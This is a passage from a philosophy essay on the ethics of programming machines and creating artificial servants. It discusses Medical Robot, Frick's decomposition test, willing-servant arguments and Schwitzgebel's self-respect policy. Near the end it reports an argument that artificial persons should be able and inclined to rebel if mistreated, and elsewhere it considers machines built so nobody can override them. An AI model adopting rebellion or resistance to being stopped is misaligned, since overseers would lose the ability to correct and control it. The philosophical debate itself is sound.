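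The policy's value depends on how well it deters kidnapping. Suppose a city has 100 kidnappings a year, with one hostage each, and human negotiators save 95 of the hostages. If the robots reduce kidnappings to two a year, two hostages die instead of five. If they reduce kidnappings only to ten, ten hostages die, and the city should have kept its negotiators.

A more extreme example is a machine that would destroy the world if anybody launched nuclear weapons at its maker's country. Francis and Karhu think that publicly programming such a machine would almost certainly be permissible if rival states were certain to behave rationally and a mishap were impossible. Nobody is likely to know that both conditions hold, so the example supports the point of principle but offers little practical guidance. A person could also announce either policy, but few people would believe that a police negotiator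 would kill a hostage, whereas a machine makes the threat credible because no person has to carry it out.

A maker who wanted to end the war could try something similar by announcing that a device would shoot any member of the assembly who vetoed the treaty. If the party leader believed this, he would probably vote for peace and live. But the threat itself would wrong him, because he has a right to use his veto, whereas nobody has a right to kidnap people. A maker who kept the device secret could not justify it as a deterrent.

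### Medical Robot

Francis and Karhu's other main argument relies on people's *ex ante interests*, meaning what is good for them in expectation, before anyone knows who will gain or lose. It does not depend on anyone changing their behaviour.

In their example, three unconscious patients have the same rare disease. Ali has blood type A, Bianca has type B and Annabelle has type AB. The disease will soon enter one of three equally likely stages, A, B or AB, and the stage will be the same in all three patients. Each stage is harmless to the patient whose blood type shares its name, but it kills the other two unless they are treated. A medical robot can give a drug either to all three patients or to none. The drug reverses the effects of the disease, so the patient who would have survived dies and the other two recover.

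| Stage of the disease | If nobody gets the drug | If everybody gets the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ali lives; Bianca and Annabelle die | Ali dies; Bianca and Annabelle live |
| B | Bianca lives; Ali and Annabelle die | Bianca dies; Ali and Annabelle live |
| AB | Annabelle lives; Ali and Bianca die | Annabelle dies; Ali and Bianca live |

The drug reduces Ali's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, because he dies in two of the three stages without it and in only one with it. It does the same for Bianca and Annabelle.

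Suppose a human operator controls the robot and knows the disease has reached the A stage. Giving the drug would mean killing Ali, who would otherwise be fine, to save the other two. Francis and Karhu expect most people to reject this, including many who would divert a runaway train from five people towards one. Philippa Foot and Thomson thought it wrong to release a gas that would save five dying patients if fumes from the machine used to do it would kill a healthy person in another room.

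But it seems permissible for an operator who does not know the stage, and has to decide immediately, to give the drug, because it halves each patient's risk of death. A programmer who has to decide before the disease progresses, and cannot change the program afterwards, knows just as little. By the time the robot gives the drug, the hospital will know which patient is about to die, but when the programmer decides, the drug is in the interest of all three. Francis and Karhu conclude that the programmer may set the robot to do what an operator who knew the stage ought not to do. If they are right, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

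This argument does not support the maker who wants the party leader dead, because before making the device, the maker already knows who will die, and the device does not improve the leader's chances of survival. The case might be different if the country had built the device a generation earlier, when any child might have grown up to be either a soldier or a stubborn politician.

### Whether it matters that nobody knows the victim

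One might object that the programmer knows the drug will kill an innocent patient, and that the patient's name doesn't matter. The Principle of Full Information, defended by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, makes this objection more precise. Under this principle, if you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way however the facts turned out, you should rank them that way now. An operator who knew the stage ought to withhold the drug, whichever stage it was, so it seems that the programmer ought to withhold it too.

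Francis and Karhu find the principle compelling in isolation but think it fits badly with other common-sense judgements. Most people believe that we should prevent one death rather than any number of headaches. People take millions of painkillers a day for minor aches, and the extra traffic from delivering them is bound to kill somebody. If we knew in advance who would die, we would presumably think it right to stop the deliveries to save them. The principle then implies that we should stop the deliveries now, which hardly anyone believes.

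They also argue directly for giving the drug when nobody knows the stage, adapting an argument from a 2016 paper by Caspar Hare. Suppose there are three separate drugs, each affecting only one patient. Ali's drug would reduce his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. It might kill him, but if he had a cancer that was 2/3 likely to kill him, a surgeon could rightly perform an operation with a 1/3 risk of death. The same reasoning applies to Bianca and Annabelle, and giving all three drugs has the same effects as giving the common one.

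This is a strong argument, but the separate drugs have an advantage if the operator knows the stage. The operator could then give them to the two patients who needed them, and nobody would die, whereas with the common drug the operator would have to choose between one life and two. The two options are equivalent only while the operator is ignorant, so Francis and Karhu still need ignorance to make a moral difference.

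Followers of T. M. Scanlon have argued about whether it does. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, holds that an act is right if we can justify it to each person by principles nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object to a principle only on their own behalf. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that contractualists disagree about whether people should base their objections on their prospects beforehand or on what happens to them. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's example of an unexploded mine is awkward for those who favour prospects. One of a hundred labourers will certainly step on the mine unless you go out in bad weather to remove it, which will give you pneumonia. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. But each labourer has only a 1% chance of suffering it, so each has an objection only a tenth as strong as yours, and on this view it seems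 that you may leave the mine where it is.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, makes a similar point about a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You can have him fire one shot through ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or fire at the other 25 boxes, whose heavier glass will stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the hostages. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. On a scale where death is 0 and life in full health is 10, a disfigured hostage ends up at 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, contractualists will tell you to save her. Rüger sees no reason why opaque boxes should make a difference. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage can expect an average of about 9.62 from the single shot and 9.52 from the alternative, so the view that prospects decide the matter implies that you should let the villain kill one of them.

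These examples are a serious problem for anyone who thinks that ex ante interests settle what is right. They are less of a problem for Francis and Karhu, who claim only that such interests provide some justification. Each patient in Medical Robot also has much more at stake than the tenth of a point that each hostage stands to gain.

There is also more than one way to be ignorant of who a victim will be. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, uses two cases by Michael Otsuka in which a government must contain a pathogen. One method will cause a man in Florida to lose his leg, and the other will kill exactly one of forty million Californians. In the first case, the Californian victim will be the only one with a particular genetic predisposition, so somebody already faces certain death, even though nobody can identify them. In the second, a roulette wheel will pick the victim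 at random, so nobody yet faces more than a tiny risk. Steuwer would allow the government to use the lethal method in the second case, but not in the first.

Applied to Medical Robot, this distinction puts the programmer in a better position than the ignorant operator. Once the disease has reached a given stage, there is already one patient whom the drug is certain to kill, but before that there may be no such patient. Francis and Karhu need only the programmer for their counterexample. However, the programmer would have to know whether the disease progressed truly at random or whether something in the patients' bodies had already determined its progress. It seems odd for the permissibility of the program to depend on that.

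Suppose the robot gives the drug and Ali dies. The hospital can truthfully tell his family that the program was in his interest when the programmer chose it. But *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism fails to show that victims of useful but risky practices ought to receive reasonable compensation. So even if the programming was permissible, the hospital needs another principle to work out what it owes the family.

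### Harms that will probably never happen

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves had already argued in 2017 that machines might sometimes ignore constraints, but for a different reason. They considered programmers who do not know whether the machine will ever have to make the choice, whereas the programmer in Medical Robot does not know who will die.

Francis and Karhu report an argument that our reason to provide a benefit is proportional to its probability, but the constraint against imposing a harm might not be proportional to the harm's probability. It might be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% risk of death for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches. If so, someone could permissibly program a machine to kill a person to cure a billion headaches, as long as there was only a 0.01% chance that it would ever be in a position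 to do so.

Francis and Karhu would find it surprising if harms and benefits differed in this way. They point out that even people who think no number of headaches could justify a killing need not accept such a difference. Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach have developed a decision theory for people with this view that includes a standard principle called Independence. Independence implies that if one option is worse than another, a 0.01% chance of the worse option is worse than a 0.01% chance of the better one, all else being equal.

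The argument also runs into difficulty when a company makes many machines. Suppose that each vehicle has a 0.01% chance of being in a collision in which it could save more people by breaking a constraint. A company that expects to sell 100,000 vehicles should expect about ten such collisions, and the chance of none is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.0045%. The company therefore cannot ignore the constraint on the ground that such a collision will probably never happen.

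Francis and Karhu concede that if the controversial premise is true, someone programming a single car in isolation could perhaps ignore the constraint. But suppose that 100,000 owners each program their own car. Each can say that their car will almost certainly never face the choice, yet about ten collisions will still occur. It is hard to believe that the constraint disappears just because the owners have divided the decision among themselves.

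### Frick's Decomposition Test

The phrase "dirty work" in the title of Francis and Karhu's paper comes from Johann Frick, who thinks that people still have to justify a harm if they get a machine to do it for them. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Frick defends the view that ex ante prospects determine what we can justify to people, but he adds a restriction, the *Decomposition Test*. It applies to procedures that divide into stages, each involving the voluntary action of an agent or of a substitute for one, such as a programmed machine. One may adopt such a procedure only if the action at every stage is justifiable to each person at that time. The program in Medical Robot presumably fails, because when the robot gives the drug at the A stage, nobody could justify this to Ali.

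Frick supports the test with a case called Automatic Experiment. A doctor has 100 patients, all children with paraplegia, and can start an automatic process that selects ten of them by a fair lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other 90. Frick thinks starting the process would be wrong, even if a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of death were in every child's ex ante interest. But he would allow the doctor to give every child a pill with the same odds. On his account, the process does something to ten particular children that nobody could justify to them at the time.

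Francis and Karhu reply that a machine's behaviour can be neither justified nor unjustified. We can ask whether people were right to program and use the machine, but once we have accounted for everything people did, nothing is left to justify. In Automatic Experiment, only the doctor's decision to start the process needs to be justified, and the doctor makes it before anybody knows which children will die.

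They do not conclude that the doctor may go ahead. They think there is something especially wrong about killing children to use their bodies for experiments, and try to show this with a variation called Postmortem Experiment. Here the doctor presses a button that immediately kills ten of the children at random. Doctors then experiment on the bodies, which none of the children objected to, and cure the other 90. No one ever harms a child whom the lottery has already picked out. If the Decomposition Test explained what was wrong with Automatic Experiment, pressing the button should be permissible, but it seems just as bad.

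This takes away Frick's best evidence for the test, since the special wrong of killing children for their bodies would explain both cases. That wrong also distinguishes them from Medical Robot, where Ali's death does nothing to help the others. In the terms of double effect, his death is a side effect of the treatment, whereas the children's deaths are a means. The test itself is not refuted, because Frick offers it as a necessary condition, so a procedure could pass and still be wrong for another reason.

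Francis and Karhu mention a harder case for this explanation only in a note. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill imagine a community whose ambulances have automatic brakes that nobody can control. The ambulance does not stop for a pedestrian if stopping would cause more than one patient on board to die. Everyone might be safer on average, and nobody uses the pedestrian's body, yet Mogensen and MacAskill think installing the brakes would intuitively be wrong. Perhaps the difference is that Ali was already in danger and the drug was an attempt to treat him, while the pedestrian was only crossing the road. If so, the argument from ex ante interests may justify far fewer programs than Medical Robot suggests.

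### When the maker wants to stop the machine

Suppose the disease has reached the A stage and the robot is about to give the drug. The programmer, who now knows that the drug will kill Ali, unexpectedly finds a way to switch the robot off. If it would be wrong to give the drug by hand, it seems right to stop the robot. But then the programmer was right to program the robot and would be equally right to override it. Francis and Karhu agree that it is irrational to program a machine when you foresee that you will override it, and that a correct moral theory cannot tell people to be irrational. They also admit that saying such cases will be rare does not answer the objection.

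One of their replies limits their claim to machines that nobody will be able to override, which is why the programmer in their original example cannot change the program. Planners should take their own future behaviour into account, and a programmer who will later switch the robot off achieves nothing by programming it. Francis and Karhu note that whatever justifies the program is also a reason to prevent later interference, although there may be practical considerations on the other side. These could be serious, since a hospital that had made its robot impossible to stop could not intervene if the drug turned out to kill two patients instead of one.

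Their other reply is that the original decision may change what is right later. Suppose we can either give ten people ten units of a resource each, or give eight of them enough for twelve units of well-being and the other two enough for only five. The unequal division averages 10.6 per person, so we might choose it and hold a fair lottery for the larger shares. After the draw we could still ignore the result and divide everything equally. But it seems we should keep to the lottery, even if we would have chosen equality without one. Francis and Karhu suggest we might likewise be permitted to leave a fairly programmed machine alone, perhaps even if somebody else programmed it.

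The lottery is a good analogy, but losing it deprives two people of a few units of well-being, whereas the program kills Ali. Even without the analogy, though, it is not obvious that the programmer should stop the robot. Stopping it would save Ali but leave Bianca and Annabelle to die without a treatment that was about to save them. A bystander who leaves it running has not killed anyone, but the programmer, who started it, may find it harder to claim that.

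### What may be lost when a machine decides

If Francis and Karhu are right, perhaps nobody's conduct needs justification at the moment the robot kills Ali. This helps their reply to Frick, but Semler thinks people lose something valuable when such decisions stop being anybody's action.

Semler imagines an executive, Camilla, who must dismiss one of two employees because of budget cuts. One choice is better than the other, but working out which would take time, and company policy allows her to delegate the decision. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. The coin is plainly unacceptable because it is unreliable. Semler stipulates that the assistant and the AI system would both make the choice Camilla would have made and give good reasons for it. But the assistant would perform a moral action, while the AI system would merely behave, as the wind does. Semler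 argues that Camilla does wrong if she turns something that should be a moral action into mere behaviour.

Part of the argument concerns Fabiana, the employee who loses her job. If the assistant dismisses her unjustly, he has wronged her, and she can demand an apology or compensation. If the AI system makes the same mistake, it has harmed her but cannot have wronged her, which is the difficulty Eggert raised about agents without duties. Semler denies that she is better off without the additional wrong, because nobody can respect her right to a fair decision if nobody can violate it. Similarly, we could avoid breaking promises by never making any, but we would lose something worth having.

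Fabiana can still complain that Camilla wronged her by delegating the decision, but Semler thinks this is the wrong complaint, because Fabiana wants to object to her dismissal. This is convincing when the machine weighs the evidence and reaches its own verdict, but less so when the maker specified the means. The programmer in Medical Robot decided that if the disease reached the A stage, the robot would give a drug that would kill Ali. Ali's family can object to that decision directly and, if it was unjustified, say that the programmer wronged him.

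Semler also thinks delegation is bad for the people who delegate. In a scenario called Moral Shrinking, AI systems become so reliable that people hand over all their moral decisions and do little except maintain the systems. Semler believes this world would be worse than ours even if the decisions were correct and people took full responsibility for the results, because moral action is valuable for its own sake. People would also get out of practice at making difficult decisions and become more isolated from one another.

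Semler objects only to delegating decisions that are difficult or have high stakes for a potential victim, such as whom a weapon should attack. Using an AI system to schedule meetings is harmless enough, even if it involves deciding whose time matters more. People may also waive the protection against delegating difficult or high-stakes decisions. Fabiana, for example, might prefer that the AI system decide, provided she can get compensation if it makes a mistake.

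This exception matters for Medical Robot. The patients are unconscious and cannot waive anything, but it is hard to imagine Ali insisting on a doctor who could wrong him if that raised his risk of death from 1/3 to 2/3. Being able to complain seems to matter little compared with that added risk. Semler's argument is stronger against the robots that kill hostages, because the police would be overriding the hostages' claims during the kidnapping and leaving nobody at the scene who could respect them. It is stronger still against a machine that decides whether the party leader should die, since he would certainly not waive his protection.

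### When the made agent is a moral agent

The reply to Frick depends on the robot not being a moral agent. Suppose the hospital instead creates a moral agent with a strong disposition to administer the drug. When the disease reaches the A stage, this agent knows that the drug will kill Ali. It is in the same position as the human operator who knew the stage, so if it was wrong for the operator to give the drug, it seems wrong for the created agent too. Somebody has to justify its action at that moment, so Frick's test applies without any dispute about whether a machine is a substitute for an agent.

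Similarly, a hospital could tell a nurse in advance to give the drug once the stage was known. The instruction would be in all three patients' ex ante interests, but many people would think the nurse should refuse. One could argue from the lottery analogy that the earlier agreement made it permissible for the nurse to go ahead. If that argument works, it would also excuse the made agent. If it does not, the hospital may program a mechanism to give the drug but may not create a moral agent to do it, even though the effects on the patients would be the same.

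Francis and Karhu consider replacing the thesis they reject with the *Reduction to Dispositions Thesis*, according to which one may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human, facing the same pattern of situations, may acquire a disposition to do it. They are undecided about this, partly because an immoral disposition may be bad in ways that a program is not. Acting morally might be part of living a good life, in which case people harm themselves by acquiring immoral dispositions. The world might also be worse if it contained somebody disposed to torture llamas, even if that person never met one.

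These considerations all apply to a moral agent that somebody makes. Setting a mechanism to kill hostages gives nobody a bad character, but creating a moral agent with the same disposition produces someone who is ready to murder hostages, even if the threat works so well that the agent never has to. If a kidnapping happens anyway, the agent commits the murder, and its maker deliberately made it willing to do so. Deterrence might still justify this in an extreme case, but the maker would have much more to justify than someone who set a mechanism.

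Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that it would sometimes be wrong to leave a decision to an artificial moral agent even if it could reason about morality as well as any human. Semler has in mind agents that are not conscious, and argues that this would affect their moral status and emotional capacities. In the longer version of the argument, a mechanic must decide whether to let a customer jump the queue because her cat is ill. It does not seem to matter whether the mechanic is human, as long as it considers everything relevant. But when a military commander must decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her, it does seem to matter whether the commander is human. Semler thinks that some decisions call for a relationship, or a way of taking responsibility, that an agent without consciousness could not offer.

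The decision whether the party leader should die for the sake of peace is much more like the commander's than the mechanic's. If Semler is right, a maker who left that decision to an agent without consciousness, however well it could reason, would have to explain why no human had made it.

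## The view that making a servant wrongs the servant

The made agent, like the party leader's family, may have a complaint against the maker. If the agent is a person, with the same moral standing as an adult human being, it could ask what right anyone had to create it just to end a war. This complaint does not depend on the killing, since the agent could make it even if it had won the leader over with a concession on the border, and perhaps even if it had enjoyed the work.

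### Persons made for a purpose

Many versions of the complaint draw on Kant's humanity formula, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant allows us to use people as means, as a taxi driver and a passenger use each other. One of his examples of what the formula forbids is borrowing money on a false promise to repay it. The lender cannot agree to this plan, because it works only if he does not know what it is. On a common reading, we treat people merely as means when we involve them in plans they could not possibly agree to.

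Willing servants are an awkward case for this reading. Nobody can ask for their consent before they exist, but once they exist they enthusiastically give it, because their maker gave them the desires that make them agree.

Kurt Baier suggested a different objection in a 1957 lecture, *The Meaning of Life*. He distinguished the purpose a person has in doing something, such as digging up a garden, from the purpose a thing has because somebody made it for some use. He thought it was insulting to attribute the second kind of purpose to a person, though not the first. Asking a man in livery at a garden party what his purpose is, for example, treats him like a gadget or a domestic animal. Baier was criticising the idea that God assigned human beings a purpose, which he found degrading.

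Pruss (2026), a philosopher writing on his blog, applies a similar thought to artificial persons. He argues that we make artifacts to serve our purposes, so making a person as an artifact treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this is true even if our purpose is for the person to live its own free life, because we have no right to impose any purpose on someone's life.

This seems too strong. A couple may have a child because they want somebody else to enjoy a life as good as theirs, and it would be odd to say they are using the child merely as a means to the child's own happiness. Pruss could reply that a child is not an artifact. But a laboratory might one day assemble an ordinary human embryo from chemicals, and it is hard to see why that child should have a complaint that other children lack. Baier's remark is harder to dismiss. The man in livery is insulted by the suggestion that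 he exists for other people's use, and that would be true of a made servant.

### Petersen's willing servants

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, accepts that artificial persons would matter as much as we do and that it would be wrong to enslave them. But he thinks slaves are people who have to work against their will, and he defends creating persons who want to do the work. *Designing People to Serve* (2011) imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which can build a person to almost any specification, out of flesh or metal. One button produces an ordinary human baby. Others produce a person with a passion for sculpture, a person who loves making others happy, and a person who enjoys freshly folded laundry as much as we enjoy a good meal. Petersen argues that it is hard to find a principled reason to stop before the laundry button, though most people would want to.

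Making a launderer might wrong it because it would not be free. Petersen replies that natural selection could eventually produce humans born with a passion for sculpture, and we would not think them less free than us. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of one of these people. Petersen finds it hard to believe that the duplicate would be less free than the original just because it came into existence differently. And if the sculptor is free, so is a launderer whose desire is equally strong. Both can reflect on what they want and reject it, just as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating. If the launderer did this, Petersen says, forcing it to carry on would be slavery.

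Petersen also denies that we would be treating the launderer merely as a means. Shopkeepers help us get what we want while pursuing ends of their own, and so does the launderer. He thinks we would even have duties to support its ends. If everybody stopped wearing clothes, we would have to dirty some for it to wash. On his view, nobody could own the launderer, but he suggests that customers might pay to have one created, much as people pay an obstetrician to help deliver a baby.

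This is a good account of how to treat a launderer who already exists, but the original complaint was about creating one. Suppose parents secretly arranged for their daughter to be born with an irresistible love of ironing because they hated doing it themselves. Once she existed, it would be cruel to keep her from ironing, but she could still object to what her parents had done.

Petersen answers that the launderer's maker has not overridden anybody's wishes. He agrees that replacing an existing person's desires with servile ones would be wrong, but the launderer never wanted anything else. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, notes that this may not be true of systems built by machine learning, since training might change desires that a system already has. Petersen's defence would then depend on whether, before that change, there was already somebody who could be brainwashed.

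Petersen thinks it would still be wrong to use the machine to design a person who strongly wants to kill, who will predictably be miserable or who craves dangerous work. His argument therefore does not support creating a person in order to have the party leader killed, though it might support creating one with a passion for peace negotiations.

### A servant who would not otherwise have existed

A life spent doing laundry might still be a poor one. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures were higher than others, and that people who had experienced both could tell us which. Petersen points out that the launderer might try both laundry and Shakespeare and prefer laundry. But suppose Shakespeare is the higher pleasure even for the launderer. Petersen then asks whom the maker has wronged. If the maker had pressed the sculptor's button instead, somebody else would have existed, so the launderer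 would not have had a better life.

This is an example of the *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. The argument for the maker's innocence runs as follows:

1. An act wrongs someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If the maker had not created this launderer, the launderer would never have existed.
3. Having a life worth living does not leave anyone worse off than never existing.
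4. So creating the launderer does not wrong the launderer.

Petersen knows that arguments like this can justify too much. In the fairy tale, the miller's daughter promises her firstborn child to Rumpelstiltskin. Without the promise she would not have married the king, and that child would never have been born, so it seems the promise cannot have wronged the child. Petersen calls this "surely counterintuitive". One solution is to say that an act can be wrong because it produces less well-being than an alternative, even if it harms nobody in particular. That might forbid making a launderer *instead of* a sculptor, but not making a launderer *as well as* a sculptor. Petersen argues that if we forbade the latter because better lives are possible, we would also have to regret the birth of every dolphin.

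Petersen concedes that allowing such additions leads towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. He admits he has no solution.

Bales attacks the first premise. Breaking a promise can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off, and so can changing your wife's order while she is away from the restaurant table because you think she should eat something healthier. But the wife already has wishes that her husband ignores, whereas the launderer had none when the maker pressed the button. In a closer case, from Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery, and the child would rather be a slave than never have existed. Bales thinks, as Kavka did, that the couple act wrongly. Schwitzgebel (2025),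 in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, adds a case in which parents have a child on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and then painlessly kill it at age nine to save money for other things.

These cases are strong evidence that a maker cannot justify everything by pointing out that the victim would not otherwise have existed. But in each case someone later does something terrible to the child, whereas nobody sells or kills the launderer, who goes home happy every evening. Petersen's critics therefore have to explain why creating the launderer is itself wrong.

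### Manipulative makers

Bartek Chomanski argued in 2019 that the problem with making willing servants lies in the maker's attitude, which shows the vice of manipulativeness. He conceded that creating such servants might benefit everybody, and that on some accounts of autonomy they would be fully autonomous. He took his account of the vice from Marcia Baron, who follows Aristotle in treating virtue as getting the amount right. A manipulative person is too ready to get others to do what he wants, and lacks a decent person's sense of how far to steer them and towards what ends. Somebody who gives a being an overwhelming desire to serve has effectively chosen its career without involving its ability to reason.

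This objection avoids the non-identity problem, because a maker can be manipulative without leaving anyone worse off. It also improves on the bare claim that making servants is unvirtuous, which Petersen had dismissed because it did not explain why. Petersen could reply that anyone who makes a person has to give it some desires. But Chomanski objects only to excessive steering. He admits that any exact threshold may be arbitrary, though he suspects that building a being 80% likely to choose a life of service would still be manipulative.

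Parents steer their children too, but they can give reasons, and the children can argue back. Nobody can reason with a being that does not exist yet. By that standard, however, giving the made agent any values at all looks manipulative, even a horror of murder. The sensible response is that instilling a horror of murder protects other people, whereas a maker who instils a love of ironing does so to get out of doing it. If so, it matters who benefits from the steering as well as how much of it there is, which brings us back to Baier's man in livery.

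Even if Chomanski is right about the maker, it does not follow that the servant is wronged. A man who writes a vicious letter to his brother and then burns it has shown a vice without wronging his brother. Chomanski's later paper, *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, argues that the wrongness of building such servants is not a sufficient reason to make it a crime.

### Bales on autonomy

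Bales argues that the maker wrongs the servant by impairing its autonomy, its ability to govern itself. Bales makes assumptions that favour Petersen's side: the servants are happy, could leave whenever they liked, and never have to do anything immoral. They are about as intelligent as we are but have no desires unrelated to their service. Schwitzgebel's 2025 draft lists Bales's paper as forthcoming in the *Philosophical Quarterly*.

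Part of Bales's argument is that an artificial butler has no aims of its own. It vacuums because its owner wants a clean room and cooks because its owner wants to eat. Bales compares it to a character in a 1973 article by Thomas Hill, a deferential wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. If her servility impairs her autonomy, the butler's must impair its autonomy even more, since she presumably has at least some desires of her own.

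This is a convincing objection to making the butler, but it does not apply to the launderer, who loves clean laundry for its own sake and would go on loving it even if nobody else cared. Bales acknowledges this. His other objection, which is meant to cover both of them, is that a person's autonomy suffers if they have their desires *because* those desires serve their creator's interests, whatever the desires are.

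Bales rejects the assumption behind Petersen's duplicate, that two beings who are now exactly alike must be equally free. He uses Alfred Mele's story of two students. Ann is naturally industrious. Beth is thriving in a more relaxed way until the dean hypnotises her into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Only Ann then seems autonomous, although their minds now work in much the same way.

But Beth had different values before the dean interfered, and Petersen agrees that it is wrong to replace an existing person's desires. For a fairer test, suppose the dean uses the Person-o-Matic to make a copy of Ann because he wants another industrious student. Many people would think badly of the dean, but it is much less obvious that the copy governs herself less than Ann does.

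Bales also discusses an account by Mele. As Bales interprets it, makers compel their creations if they give them desires that the creations are practically unable to shed. Humans may have such desires too, like the desire for food, but we have many others. A mere servant has only desires connected with its service, and it cannot shed them. This is a better argument, but a maker could address the problem by giving the launderer friends, hobbies and the ability to lose interest in laundry. Bales accepts that ensuring an agent serves us to some extent need not impair its autonomy. He also claims only that we have strong reasons not to create willing servants, reasons that other considerations might outweigh.

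### Self-respect

In their chapter on designing AI, Schwitzgebel and Garza proposed a Self-Respect Design Policy, under which artificial beings who deserve as much moral consideration as humans should have "an appropriate appreciation of their value and moral status". They also said such beings should be free to explore values other than those their makers might impose.

Schwitzgebel defends the policy with the example of Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is an artificial companion who lives for a girl called Josie and would gladly die to make Josie's life even modestly better. She ends up in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. Schwitzgebel thinks creating her would be an atrocity, though a beautiful and pleasant one, because her makers left her unable to value herself as Josie's equal. Douglas Adams's talking cow is a more extreme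 case. It recommends parts of its body to diners and then goes off to shoot itself. Petersen mentions the cow too, and says creating it would probably be wrong.

In one of his arguments for self-respect, Schwitzgebel asks you to imagine seeing a train full of passengers in a mirror. You think they all deserve respect, and then you realise that one of them is you. It would be strange to conclude that this passenger alone deserves none. The example shows that Klara is mistaken about her own worth, but not how bad it is to create someone who makes that mistake. To argue that it is bad, Schwitzgebel relies partly on inviting readers to agree that the universe is better if people recognise their own value. He expects classical utilitarians to disagree with him. Petersen describes himself as a utilitarian, so their disagreement may simply reflect their different moral theories.

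Petersen could also say that plenty of self-respecting people do menial work. Schwitzgebel agrees, and describes Cam, who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since the 1980s. Cam enjoys the job, spends his evenings reading and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Schwitzgebel would have no objection to a robot that chose a similar life for similar reasons, ideally after it had a long time to explore its values. But such a robot would not give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it, and it would quit if the job became unpleasant.

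Such a robot would be neither "safe" nor "aligned" in Schwitzgebel's sense. He calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save a child's life is admirable, but it would be a mistake to do so to save the child's left hand or to spare a comrade a 5% risk of death. A fully safe and aligned person would have to be willing to make all three sacrifices. Schwitzgebel concludes that no artificial person should be both safe and aligned. In *Humanlike* (2026), a book-length draft, he holds that such beings should be able and inclined to rebel if people mistreat them.

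The launderer may not fail this test. A launderer who refused to handle toxic chemicals, and walked out when its employer insisted, would be much more like Cam than like Klara. It would still lack the years of exploration that Schwitzgebel and Garza think a person should have before settling on a career. A maker could provide those years, but the launderer might then choose a different career, such as sculpture.

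### Controlling a servant and disowning its acts

A maker faces the same difficulty in answering the leader's widow. Suppose the maker created an agent that, like Klara, valued peace above everything else, and the agent killed the leader to get the treaty through. The maker might say that the killing was the agent's own decision, but the agent made that decision because of values the maker had chosen to give it. The more completely a maker fixes an agent's values, the harder it is to disown what the agent does because of them.

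A maker who lets the agent develop its own values can more easily deny responsibility for what the agent does. But it may then decide that the war is none of its business and leave to do something else. The maker will have created a person, possibly a very good one, who is not much use as a servant.

Petersen thinks that servants can act freely on desires their makers gave them. If he is right, the agent may be guilty of murder, but that would not make the maker any less guilty, even if the maker, like the dinner host, had only picked someone who would freely choose to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that few people have explored how ordinary manipulation compares with the total manipulation found in debates about free will. The next section takes up whether a designed agent can be responsible.

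A maker can also avoid creating a person. Schwitzgebel recommends this to anyone who wants a safe and aligned machine, and Bryson thinks people should build only robots to which their owners owe nothing. There is then no servant who could be wronged, but the maker also can't point to a choice by the machine that could limit their own responsibility.

The most promising solution is to control only some of the agent's values. Suppose a maker gives the launderer a love of laundry, an ordinary conscience and plenty of other interests. The launderer does the laundry most days. If it robs a bank, nothing the maker chose made it a thief, because a love of clean laundry rarely gives anybody a reason to commit a crime.

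A passion for ending a war often conflicts with an agent's conscience. If the maker gives the agent a desire for peace so strong that it overwhelms its conscience, the maker is to blame for making the desire that strong. An agent with a weaker desire is less likely to kill, and the maker has a better excuse if it kills anyway, but it may also give up when a leader keeps vetoing a peace treaty.

How much the maker loses by this depends on what they want. A maker who would be appalled by a killing loses nothing they should want when the agent refuses to kill. They lose something only when it refuses decent work because it would rather do something else, and people who employ human negotiators already live with that risk. Such makers can largely escape the dilemma by accepting an agent that sometimes says no. A maker who wants the leader dead cannot escape it this way, because to be confident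 of getting what they want, they would have to make sure the agent was willing to kill, and then they could not disown the killing.

Schwitzgebel allows that the Self-Respect Design Policy might have exceptions, for instance if the only way to save humanity were to create a single superintelligent person who was safe and aligned. Even if such an emergency justified making the servant, its maker would have fixed its values as completely as possible, and so would find it especially hard to disown anything it did because of those values.

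## Whether an agent made for a purpose can be responsible for what it does

Petersen thinks that made servants can act freely, while Patrick Todd thinks that an agent whose maker has determined everything it does is not responsible for any of it. Philosophers often approach this disagreement through Alfred Mele's story of the goddess Diana and a man, Ernie, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006).

### Diana and Ernie

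Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event, which Mele calls E, to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe just before she acts. From these she works out that a zygote, or fertilised egg, with one exact arrangement of atoms will develop into a man who brings E about. She assembles the zygote inside a woman called Mary, and it grows into Ernie. Thirty years later Ernie deliberates rationally, judges that action A is best and performs it because of that judgement. His action brings about E.

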